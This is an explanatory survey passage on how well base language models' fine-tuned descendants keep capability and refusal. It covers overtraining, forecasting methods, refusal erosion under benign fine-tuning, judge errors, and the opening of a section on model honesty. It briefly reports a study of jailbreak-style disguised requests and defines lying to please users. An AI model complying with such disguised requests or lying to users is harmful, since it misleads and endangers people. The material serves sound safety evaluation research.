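Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, measured what descendants forget. They used OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. These copies suit a progeny test because they differ in little except the amount of pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on the same instruction data, tuned the learning rate for each, and averaged three runs.

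The copies' own scores rose steadily with more pretraining, but their descendants' scores did not. After fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH conversation dataset, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. Overall, its descendants did about as well as those of a copy that had seen only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". *EvoLM* (2025) points out that earlier evidence for the benefits of very long pretraining came mainly from models that had not been trained further, where the problem would not show up.

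The proposed cause is that long pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to any change in its weights. Springer and colleagues tested this by pretraining much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage grew with the amount of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

More pretraining makes a model a worse parent once the damage from fine-tuning grows faster than the model improves. Suppose pretraining doubles twice, and perplexity before fine-tuning falls from 30 to 26 to 24, while the increase caused by fine-tuning grows from 1 to 3 to 7. Perplexity after fine-tuning is then 31, 29 and 31, so the middle model is the best parent even though the last has the lowest perplexity before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate does more damage, so the turning point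 comes earlier in pretraining.

It isn't clear how many widely used models are past that point. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B reached its turning point at about 2,500. If the turning point depends on that ratio, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to show the effect. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

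Later work has questioned whether the number of tokens is the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, so copies saved later also had a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, separated the two factors by studying models whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In two such models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. If tokens alone were responsible, both should have risen gradually.

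Rofin and colleagues say their evidence is correlational, and the small models in the original study complicate their account. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for all of those models, regardless of how many tokens each was trained on, and sensitivity still grew with more pretraining. A longer schedule spends more steps at low rates, so the two findings may be compatible, but neither study settles the matter.

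Capability after fine-tuning also depends on the fine-tuning recipe. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters with different learning rates. When the models had learned the new data equally well, those trained with lower rates had forgotten less. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports two other methods that reduced the harm from overtraining in OLMo-1B. One shifts gradually from the pretraining objective to the instruction data, and the other mixes some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data throughout.

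The harm from overtraining therefore depends partly on the fine-tuning recipe. The copy trained on 2.3 trillion tokens is the better parent when the recipe has an abrupt switch and a high learning rate, but the copy trained on 3 trillion may be better with a gentler recipe. A panel with only gentle recipes could miss the problem, and many hobbyists who fine-tune the model won't use such recipes.

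Longer pretraining might also affect how much a model's descendants differ from one another. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes fine-tuning copies of one language model saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, with a small disturbance added during fine-tuning. In small vision models, longer pretraining made the outcome less sensitive to such disturbances. In language models the effect was inconsistent, and longer pretraining sometimes made the outcome more sensitive. The paper measures how far apart the resulting weights are in terms of training loss, so its results don't show how much refusal or any other behavior would vary.

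The effect is small next to the differences in Zhang and colleagues' panel. A gap of 2% or 3% can reverse the ranking of two copies of one model, but it won't put a 1-billion-parameter model ahead of a good 14-billion-parameter one. The effect matters because it shows that a model's own score can fail to predict its value as a parent, even among models that share a developer, an architecture and a source of data.

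### How dairy breeders stopped waiting for daughters

Fine-tuning every candidate many times is expensive, just as testing bulls was. A bull was about five years old before his first daughters had milk records. Genomic selection, which Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard proposed in 2001, predicts a bull's breeding value from his DNA soon after birth. It became practical once laboratories could cheaply read tens of thousands of DNA markers, places where DNA commonly differs between cattle. The United States published its first official genomic evaluations of Holsteins in 2009, and breeders now use many young bulls widely before any of their daughters have given milk.

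The method has three steps:

1. Collect a reference population of animals that have both marker data and good records, such as bulls with many milking daughters.
2. Estimate how much each marker raises or lowers the trait. There are often more markers than animals, so the estimates need shrinkage, as in BLUP.
3. Read a newborn calf's markers and add up their estimated effects.

A common approximation for the accuracy of the result is √(*N*/(*N* + *M*/*h*²)), where *N* is the number of reference animals with one record each, *h*² is heritability and *M* is the effective number of DNA segments that animals inherit independently. This formula has the same form as the one for daughters. If *M* is 1,000 and heritability is 0.25, *M*/*h*² is 4,000. A reference population of 4,000 gives an accuracy of 0.71, the same as testing 15 daughters, and 20,000 animals give 0.91, the same as 75 daughters.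 Using a reference population saves a lot of testing because the same one serves every calf born afterward, whereas each bull needs daughters of his own.

Breeders still have to measure animals, because they can estimate a marker's effect only by comparing it with performance records. Most markers are just close to the genes that matter, and that association weakens as DNA recombines in each generation. Effects estimated in Holsteins predict poorly in other breeds. Breeders also need new records before they can predict a new trait, such as methane emissions. For familiar traits, farms produce records as a by-product of selling milk, so data from young bulls' daughters keep the predictions up to date.

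A forecast for base models likewise requires a measurement of the candidate that takes little compute and, usually, a reference set of models whose descendants have already been tested. The hardest test is to predict results for a model series with no members in the reference set, which is like predicting for a new breed.

### Forecasting from relatives

Tamura and colleagues, whose 2,934 models appeared in the first section, predict a model's results partly from its family tree. Their method gives each model *u* a short list of numbers, *m*ᵤ, and each test question *i* another, *x*ᵢ. To predict the chance that the model answers correctly, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It chooses all the lists to minimize

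(error on known answers) + *w*₁ × (squared distances between linked models' lists) + *w*₂ × (squared distances between similar questions' lists),

plus a small penalty on large numbers. Two models are linked if one is a fine-tuned or merged version of the other. The *w*₁ term pulls a descendant's list toward its parent's, much as BLUP does with the estimates for related bulls, so a model with few known answers gets a prediction close to its relatives' results.

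In the first experiment, all the models descended from Qwen2.5-7B. Tamura and colleagues fitted the method to 105 of them and predicted the scores of 18 others. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.719. Averaging the results of a model's relatives gave 0.367, and a neural network given each model's type and size but not its parents gave 0.460. These figures are rough because there were only 18 test models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.719 correlation is about 0.38 to 0.89.

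The second experiment used the whole collection, with 200 models held out for testing. The correlation was 0.579 for the full method, 0.523 for the relatives' average and 0.256 for the neural network. In this mixed set, the relatives' scores therefore accounted for most of the full method's predictive power.

The experiments held out individual models rather than whole series, so they don't show how well the method would work for a new series. The method also treats every link alike, although a brief fine-tune changes a model much less than a long one. And it relies on test results from a model's relatives. If a newly released base model has no descendants, the only close relative of its first fine-tune may be the base model itself, which brings back the problem with using a base model's own scores.

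*PhyloLM* predicts benchmark scores from the similarity of models' outputs instead of from recorded parentage. It gives each model 128 short fragments of text, samples 32 continuations of each, and compares the first few characters with those of other models. In a demanding test, a regression learned from all series of models but one and predicted scores for the series left out. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68 over two sets of fragments and six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Because the method needs a model's outputs, it can only predict scores for descendants that already exist, which could save the cost of testing them.

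### Forecasting from paired answers

A base model often can't write a usable answer to a request, but it may still assign a higher probability to a good answer than to a bad one. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test called RuDE. One language model writes an answer that meets every item on a list of criteria, and a second answer of similar length that fails to meet a chosen number of them. Another language model checks both. The score is the share of pairs in which the base model favors the better answer.

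The test has 28,683 pairs covering medical advice, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. Li and colleagues ran it on 16 pretrained-only models with between 4 billion and about a trillion parameters. They compared each model's score with its instruction-tuned version's results on the benchmarks that the questions came from, and found correlations above 0.90. Scores on standard knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, correlated only weakly with the instruction-tuned models' results on the medical benchmark.

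These correlations are weaker evidence of parental value than they seem. Each base model has only one descendant in the comparison, usually made by the base model's own developer with a recipe that other developers didn't use. A company that is good at pretraining may also be good at instruction tuning, which would raise the correlation even if the base models were equally good parents. The range of model sizes also raises it, although the poor showing of the knowledge tests suggests that size isn't the whole explanation.

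Some of the smaller models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Even with the easiest pairs in each subject, Qwen2.5-7B favored the better answer only 41% of the time on average. The test presents the answers as options A and B, so it may partly measure whether a model can handle that format.

Li and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B on the medical benchmark with the same recipe, 200 steps of one reinforcement learning method. The final ranking matched the ranking by RuDE score. Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-7B, which a forecast based on size would have got wrong. A random ordering of three models would match one time in six, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

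RuDE isn't fitted to particular models, so it doesn't need a reference set and can be applied to a new series immediately. Its criteria include refusing harmful requests, but Li and colleagues compared the scores with results on the four general benchmarks, not with refusal rates. A good RuDE score therefore isn't evidence that a model's descendants will refuse them.

### Forecasting from short trial runs

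Another way to save money is to stop fine-tuning early and predict the final score. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) runs the first 100 steps of a recipe and records ten measurements, such as how steadily the training error falls. It adds 14 measurements of the dataset, including its size and the share of near-duplicates. A predictor trained on earlier, completed runs then estimates the final score from these measurements.

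The main experiment used more than 1,300 completed fine-tunes of one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different data and settings. On 370 runs not used to build the predictor, the typical error on MMLU was 1.5 points, and 95% of predictions were within 3 points. Extrapolating from early progress in a run gave a typical error of 7.4 points. Using only the dataset measurements or only the trial run gave a typical error of about 3.5 points.

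In the same results, the reported errors and shares of explained variance imply that the 370 scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, even though all came from one base model. Only 44% of the runs scored above 50%. The datasets varied widely in quality, so careful developers would see less variation, but the spread still shows how much a fine-tuning recipe can affect a base model's knowledge.

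TuneAhead predicts which recipe will work for a given base model, but it is less practical for comparing base models. Luo and colleagues trained a new predictor for each base model, using 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 450 of Qwen2-0.5B, with typical errors of 5.0 and 3.8 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, 400 runs already give a base model's average with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so anyone with enough runs to calibrate the predictor would hardly need it to compare averages. It could still help find unusually bad recipes among thousands of others, provided they resemble those in the reference set.

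Luo and colleagues also predicted scores on TruthfulQA, with a typical error of 2.2 points. They warn that the method is not a safety filter, because it doesn't assess the purpose or effects of a fine-tune.

In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) designed short trial runs to work across model series. They first argue that a model's current scores alone can't always predict how it will respond to training. Suppose two models have identical scores, but a certain kind of training would raise one by 2 points and the other by 10. A forecast based only on current scores must be the same for both, so it will be wrong by at least 4 points for one of them.

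To tell such models apart, Liu and colleagues give each one four very short training runs on artificial tasks, such as rewriting symbols and summarizing tables. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the model and lasts eight steps, with 32 examples. They record how each run changes the model's performance in mathematics, code, science, reading and general text. They use these 20 changes to predict what will happen when the model trains on real examples of mathematics, code, science or reading.

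They developed the method on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters, each time predicting results for one series from the other two. These predictions had a 39% lower squared error than forecasts based on current scores. They then fixed their predictions for two new models before running the training that would test those predictions. The squared error was 72% to 78% lower for GLM-4-9B, depending on the version of the method, and 78% lower for Granite-3.1-8B with the best version. Since nobody could adjust the predictions afterward, this is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated once all the results are known.

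The method was less reliable in other respects. One version predicted the wrong direction of change in GLM's response to science training in every case that could be scored. For Granite, the version chosen in advance to predict whether scores would rise or fall had an accuracy of 0.657, practically the same as the 0.654 achieved by predicting from current scores. The experiments also covered only five base models, with 27 lightly trained copies of each as starting points.

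Most importantly, Liu and colleagues predict the effect of only eight training steps. Real fine-tuning often runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, and a model's first response to training may not show what it will have forgotten by the end.

### How far the forecasts reach

The table compares what researchers have tried to predict and how they checked the results.

| Forecast | Outcome predicted | Main check | Tried on unseen series? | Safety or honesty outcome? |
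|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage (Tamura and colleagues) | Benchmark scores of a descendant | 18 and 200 held-out models | No, held out individual models | No |
| Similar outputs (*PhyloLM*) | Benchmark scores of an existing model | Leaving out one series at a time | Yes | TruthfulQA |
| Paired answers (Li and colleagues) | Scores after instruction tuning | Correlation across base models, plus three models with one recipe | Yes, since it fits nothing to any series | No |
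| 100-step trial runs (Luo and colleagues) | Final score of one fine-tune | 370 held-out runs | No, needs a new predictor for each base model | TruthfulQA |
| Four very short trainings (Liu and colleagues) | Change after eight steps of training | Predictions fixed in advance for two new models | Yes | No |

None of these checks uses refusal as the outcome. A capability forecast could stand in for a refusal forecast only if the base models with the most capable descendants also had the descendants that refuse most reliably, and none of these studies tests that.

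Refusal may also be harder to predict from relatives. Among the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, predictions made by averaging relatives' results had a correlation of 0.61 with actual scores on a test of multi-step reasoning, but only 0.18 on a test of instruction following. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes instruction following more than it changes specialized knowledge or complex reasoning. Developers usually teach refusal at the same stage as instruction following, so fine-tuning could change it just as much. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 18 models, and in the larger mixed set the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.37.

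Calibrating a forecast of refusal would require a reference set of base models whose descendants had already been tested for refusal. Dairy breeders have many thousands of bulls with milking daughters, but Zhang and colleagues' panel has 61 base models, and many of these are different sizes or instruction-tuned versions of the same few designs.

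## Refusal after ordinary fine-tuning

None of those forecasts covers refusal, so the only way to learn how reliably a base model's descendants refuse is to fine-tune some and test them. Several groups have done this with ordinary training data, such as conversations, coding exercises and school mathematics. Fine-tuning on such data can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful and nobody is trying to remove refusal.

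### From answers to a score

A refusal test gives a model a fixed list of harmful requests. A second model, called the judge, labels each answer, and the score is the share of answers with a particular label. SORRY-Bench, a widely used test, has 440 requests in 44 categories. Its judge, a small Mistral model trained on 2,640 human-labeled answers, decides whether each answer fulfills the request. The judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, is 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

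Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, instead classifies whether an answer is unsafe, which is different from whether it fulfills the request. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues give an example in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. When a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, a fine-tuned Llama model replied with a vague remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted the request as fulfilled, but a toxicity detector scored the reply only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

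A safety score here is the percentage of answers the judge labels safe. Compliance is the percentage of harmful requests the judge labels as fulfilled, so lower is better.

### Four base models and 264 descendants

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues came close to a progeny test in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, the study that chose its ingredients by their popularity on Hugging Face. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and fine-tuned each with LoRA and three other methods that leave the original weights unchanged:

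- IA³ trains vectors that scale some of the signals inside the model.
- Prompt-Tuning trains a short sequence of artificial tokens and puts it before every request.
- P-Tuning also trains artificial tokens, but with a more flexible template.

LoRA and IA³ are adapter methods, and the other two are prompt methods. The researchers tested each method in six settings, which differed in dataset (two collections of ordinary conversations), learning rate, number of passes through the data and type of training. Four settings trained the model to imitate good answers, and two used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favor the better of two answers. DPO didn't work with Gemma for technical reasons, which left 88 configurations. The researchers ran each one three times, producing 264 descendants.

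Llama Guard 2 judged the answers to 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The researchers excluded 10 descendants that produced invalid numbers and 19 whose conversation had become extremely poor, leaving 235.

| Base model | Own safety score | Descendants made | Excluded | Change in safety after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 93.94 | 72 | 17 | Little change with any method |
| Gemma | 92.12 | 48 | 4 | Fell on average, and in all 11 categories |
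| Qwen | 83.94 | 72 | 2 | Rose slightly; standard deviation 5.82 |
| Mistral | 55.15 | 72 | 6 | Varied most; standard deviation 14.81 |

The average change in safety score was −2.58 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but it combines gains from some recipes with losses from others. IA³ raised scores significantly, LoRA's gain fell just short of significance, and both prompt methods lowered scores significantly. The effects also depended on the base model. With Mistral, the adapter methods often raised scores, while P-Tuning caused the largest drops in the study. Qwen and Gemma stayed near their original scores with adapter methods but fell with P-Tuning.

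Gemma was the only base model whose descendants were, on average, significantly less safe than their parent, even though it was almost as safe as Llama before fine-tuning (304 safe answers out of 330, compared with Llama's 310). In matched comparisons, Gemma's descendants lost significantly more safety than Qwen's, but the difference between Gemma and Llama wasn't significant.

Gemma's losses don't necessarily make it a worse parent than Qwen, because Gemma started 8 points higher. Taraghi and colleagues also compared final scores for one group of recipes. Mistral's descendants gave the most unsafe answers, followed by Qwen's, Gemma's and Llama's. The base models' own scores had the same order, so choosing by those scores would have picked the parent with the safest descendants. With only four models, a random ordering would match one time in 24, so this is modest evidence that own scores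 are useful.

### What could distort the comparison

Some of the difference in spread comes from the percentage scale, since Llama could gain at most 6 points and Mistral 45. Mistral's standard deviation is 2.5 times Qwen's in percentage points, but only about 1.4 times Qwen's in log-odds calculated around each model's own score.

The exclusions matter most for Llama. Thirteen of the 19 descendants with very poor conversation were Llama models made with Prompt-Tuning, and two more Llama Prompt-Tuning models produced invalid numbers. That left at most three of the original 18, and the finding that Llama is stable with every method rests partly on those few. The researchers reasonably point out that people are unlikely to use a badly damaged model, but a base model that breaks this often under a common method has a weakness as a parent.

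The published figures give a rough idea of how much excluding runs changes the averages. In one group of recipes, Prompt-Tuning lowered safety by 6.3 points after exclusions. The same paper's check with a second judge, which appears to include every run, implies a drop of about 10 points.

The standard deviations also understate the variation among individual descendants, because the researchers averaged the repeated runs of each configuration before calculating them. If the random seed alone caused a standard deviation of 4 points, Qwen's 5.82 would correspond to about 6.7 for single descendants. Another reason Gemma's average is hard to compare with the others is that its family included no DPO runs, and DPO gave much more consistent results than imitation (a standard deviation of 3.45 against 9.85).

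Settings within a method can matter too. P-Tuning with 20 artificial tokens lowered safety by 15.3 points on average, but with 50 and 100 tokens it raised safety by 2.3 and 2.6 points. None of the differences in safety between settings was significant, and Taraghi and colleagues conclude that such settings change the size of the effects but not the broad pattern. Even so, this evidence is too weak to support a general warning against P-Tuning.

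Four base models are also too few to estimate how much base models differ. The variance of the four models' own scores is about 322, but it falls to 28 without Mistral, which its developers describe as having no moderation mechanism. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether the comparison includes one model released without safety training.

The main results extend beyond training on conversations. The researchers made 96 more descendants by training the same four models on coding exercises, using only the gentler settings. Safety fell significantly overall, by about as much as in the matching conversation runs.

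### Eight base models with the same recipes

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a true panel. They fine-tuned each of eight instruction-tuned models with LoRA on five ordinary datasets, using three seeds per dataset, so every base model has 15 descendants. Each run lasted 200 steps and used 1,600 examples. The table gives compliance with 288 harmful requests.

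| Base model | Own compliance (%) | Lowest descendant (%) | Highest descendant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 0.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 0.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 1.7 | 23.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 21.9 | 91.7 |

A model's own compliance is a poor predictor of its worst descendant's compliance. Kendall's τ between the first and last columns is 0, meaning that equal numbers of model pairs keep and change their order. Without Ministral, which is worst in both columns, τ is −0.33, with 6 pairs keeping their order, 13 changing it and 2 tied.

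The worst result among 15 descendants is a noisy measure, but the published ranges also settle some comparisons between family averages. Nine of Llama's descendants complied with 34% to 59% of requests and six with 0.3% to 1.4%, so the family average must be at least 22%. The ranges for Gemma's descendants put their average at no more than about 16%. On this panel, Llama's descendants therefore complied more on average than Gemma's, even though Llama itself complied only a tenth as often as Gemma.

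Whether Llama's or Gemma's descendants complied more often depended on the fine-tuning data. All nine Llama models trained on general instructions or coding requests (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) complied more often than any of Gemma's descendants. All six Llama models trained on the other two datasets, which contain school mathematics and medical exam questions, complied less often than any of Gemma's descendants. This base–recipe interaction is strong enough to change which model is the better parent. In another interaction, the mathematics data raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B but by less than 10 points in every other model.

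Llama's descendants looked stable in Taraghi and colleagues' study and fragile in this one. The two studies used different versions of Llama, different data and different LoRA settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflicting results. Describing Llama as robust or fragile without naming the fine-tuning recipes would therefore be a mistake.

Cao and colleagues also investigated what fine-tuning changes inside a model. For each base model, they fitted a simple classifier that uses the model's internal signals to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the descendants. At the last token of the request, it worked as well in all 138 descendants, including 18 made by training all the weights, as in the base models. At the last token before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank, and it shrank more in descendants that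 had lost more of their refusal. Those descendants therefore still carry the information that a request is harmful, but they refuse less often. The experiment doesn't establish whether the smaller gap causes the loss of refusal.

Measuring that gap takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. The measurement ranks the descendants of one base model fairly well, but is unreliable for comparing base models. Gemma descendants whose compliance rose by at most 8 points kept only 42% to 50% of the original gap, while Qwen3-32B descendants whose compliance rose by 11 to 20 points kept 57% to 76%. A progeny test based on this measurement could therefore put the two families in the wrong order.

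### Seeds and languages

The random seed alone can change a descendant's refusal rate. In Cao and colleagues' panel, compliance differed by a median of 5 points among three runs with the same base model and data, and in one case by 26 points. The median difference implies a typical standard deviation of about 3 points. The most extreme case among Fraser and colleagues' fine-tunes, the range of 0.73 to 0.82 mentioned earlier, implies a standard deviation of about 4 points.

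Some of this variation arises because most models choose words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying across repeated runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These switches matter a great deal for a single dangerous request but largely cancel out in an overall score. If 19.4% of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests were decided by coin toss and the rest were fixed, the overall score would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Fraser and colleagues found more variation than this in some cases, and repeated tests of a fine-tuned model generally varied more than repeated tests of its base model.

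In another experiment, they tested whether the loss of refusal comes from the data's content or from fine-tuning itself. They kept the questions in two instruction datasets but replaced the answers with answers from a small Llama model. Training Llama on its own answers caused much less harm than training it on the originals. A panel whose answers came from one of the base models under comparison could therefore favor that model. Taraghi and colleagues avoided this in their coding experiment by choosing data that none of their four model series had produced.

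The choice of base model could still make a large difference if base models differ by more than seeds do. The best estimate so far comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They gave 75 small pretrained-only models the same safety training, with two seeds each, and tested the results on harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. About half of the variation in average failure to refuse came from the pretraining data, a third from differences between pretraining runs on the same data, and a fifth from the safety-training seed. The base model therefore accounts for about 0.8 of the variation (the intraclass correlation), with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The seeds changed only the order of the training examples, so a panel with more varied recipes would probably give a lower figure.

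Changing the language of the training data can have a larger effect than changing the seed. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English and translate them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on each language version, using three seeds. Including longer runs, runs with changed settings and the original models, they tested 357 models. The table gives compliance for the three smallest base models on the English version of SORRY-Bench, averaged over seeds.

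| Base model | Own compliance (%) | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Gemma itself has the lowest compliance, but its descendants have the highest average across these three languages, at 71%, compared with 60% for Qwen's and 46% for Llama's. When the researchers reduced the LoRA update to a quarter of its strength, the averages were 42% for Gemma's descendants, 60% for Qwen's and 40% for Llama's. Gemma and Llama were then nearly tied, and Qwen ranked clearly last because its descendants had the highest compliance.

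Testing only in English can miss changes in refusal. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful requests in English hardly changed after English training and usually fell after training in other languages. But after training on Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The tests in other languages are also subject to translation errors, because the judge scored machine translations of the answers. Reviewers found at least 91% of the sampled translations accurate from six of the languages, but only 74% from Irish and Tagalog.

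Qwen3-0.6B appears to become safer in the table, but its compliance with harmless requests also fell, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down. After five passes through the data, compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero across the models they tested, apparently because the models could no longer answer properly.

### Broken answers and unreliable judges

A broken model can also look more dangerous than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on five ordinary datasets. They tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

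One of the datasets, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. After training on it, a Qwen3-4B model often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Similar problems occurred in Qwen3-8B and with a dataset of yes/no questions.

The next table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. For each dataset, it uses the descendant that performed best on its training task.

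| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model itself) | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Science problems with reasoning | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 6.5 | 35.8 |

Across all four datasets, the standard deviation is 1.8 points for Llama's descendants and 14.6 for Qwen's. Without ARC, it is 2.2 for Llama's and 0.8 for Qwen's, so one doubtful result makes Qwen's family look much less steady than Llama's instead of steadier. Even if every response from Qwen's ARC descendant were counted as safe, the standard deviation for Qwen's family would still be 3.4, mostly because of that descendant, which had stopped answering.

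The effect of judge errors on the spread depends on whether the error rates are the same for every descendant. Suppose a judge detects 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones for every descendant. Descendants that are truly unsafe 10% and 40% of the time would then score 13.5% and 39%. The order stays the same, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.5. But if the judge makes more errors on descendants with strange answers, the difference in errors looks like a real difference in safety. Rerunning the test won't reveal this problem, because the judge will probably make the same mistakes.

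When researchers compare family averages in a progeny test, an error of this kind cancels out if it affects a recipe equally for every base model. But if it affects only some base models, as with ARC and Qwen, it looks like an interaction between base model and recipe.

Judges can also label normal answers differently. As a check, Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 19,800 answers that Llama Guard 2 had already labeled. The labels matched for 86% to 93% of the answers, depending on the method, and both judges ranked the methods in the same order. But the differences between methods varied in size with the judge. The share of unsafe answers was 16.3 percentage points higher for P-Tuning than for IA³ with Llama Guard's labels, and 11.4 points higher with GPT-4.1's.

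The choice of requests can even change the direction of an effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. The final version gave clearly fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 harmful requests from another collection, BeaverTails, even though the same judge was used for both. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, also warns against relying on one benchmark. It cites an audit in which published models from one family did well on some safety tests and badly on others.

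The result also depends on the question the judge answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose overall. A researcher could report that longer training made the same descendants safer or less safe, depending on which of the two the judge scored.

### Separating unsafe models from broken ones

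The simplest precaution is to give the judge a separate label for incoherent answers. Cao and colleagues' judge labelled each answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherence. They also used a second judge, which agreed with the first about compliance on 98.7% of answers from the seven main models and their LoRA descendants. Agreement fell to 93.3% for models with all their weights retrained, whose answers were less fluent. Low agreement on one group of descendants suggests that people should read some of the answers.

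Harmless requests provide another check, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score, and a model that can no longer answer at all may get one too. If a descendant's compliance with harmful requests falls from 80% to 40% while its compliance with harmless ones stays at 95%, it has probably become more selective. If both rates fall by half, it has probably become less capable.

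Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's answers with another language model, because unusually high values can reveal incoherent text. They also recommend measuring accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Researchers can then compare base models after they have learned the task about equally well, instead of after the same number of training steps.

These checks can identify a broken descendant, but they can't show what its refusal rate would have been if it still worked. Excluding broken descendants removes the tail of the distribution, as with Llama in Taraghi and colleagues' study, while including them confuses incompetence with danger. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the share of descendants that broke separately from the refusal rates of the rest. A developer who tests every model before release could treat the broken share as wasted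 computing and choose a base model mainly by the refusal rates of the working descendants.

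## Honesty after fine-tuning

A judge can usually recognize a refusal from the answer alone, but recognizing a lie also requires knowing what the model would have said without a reason to lie.

Honesty means saying what one takes to be true. Tests of honesty often measure one of three other things:

- Accuracy is whether the things a model takes to be true really are true.
- Calibration is whether its confidence fits its record. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.
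- Faithfulness is whether an answer agrees with a text or image supplied with the question, even if that source is wrong.

A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is inaccurate but honest, whereas a model that has learned the right date is dishonest if it gives a wrong one to please the user.

### Separating belief from statement

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to say something else. The paper leaves open whether language models have beliefs in the human sense.

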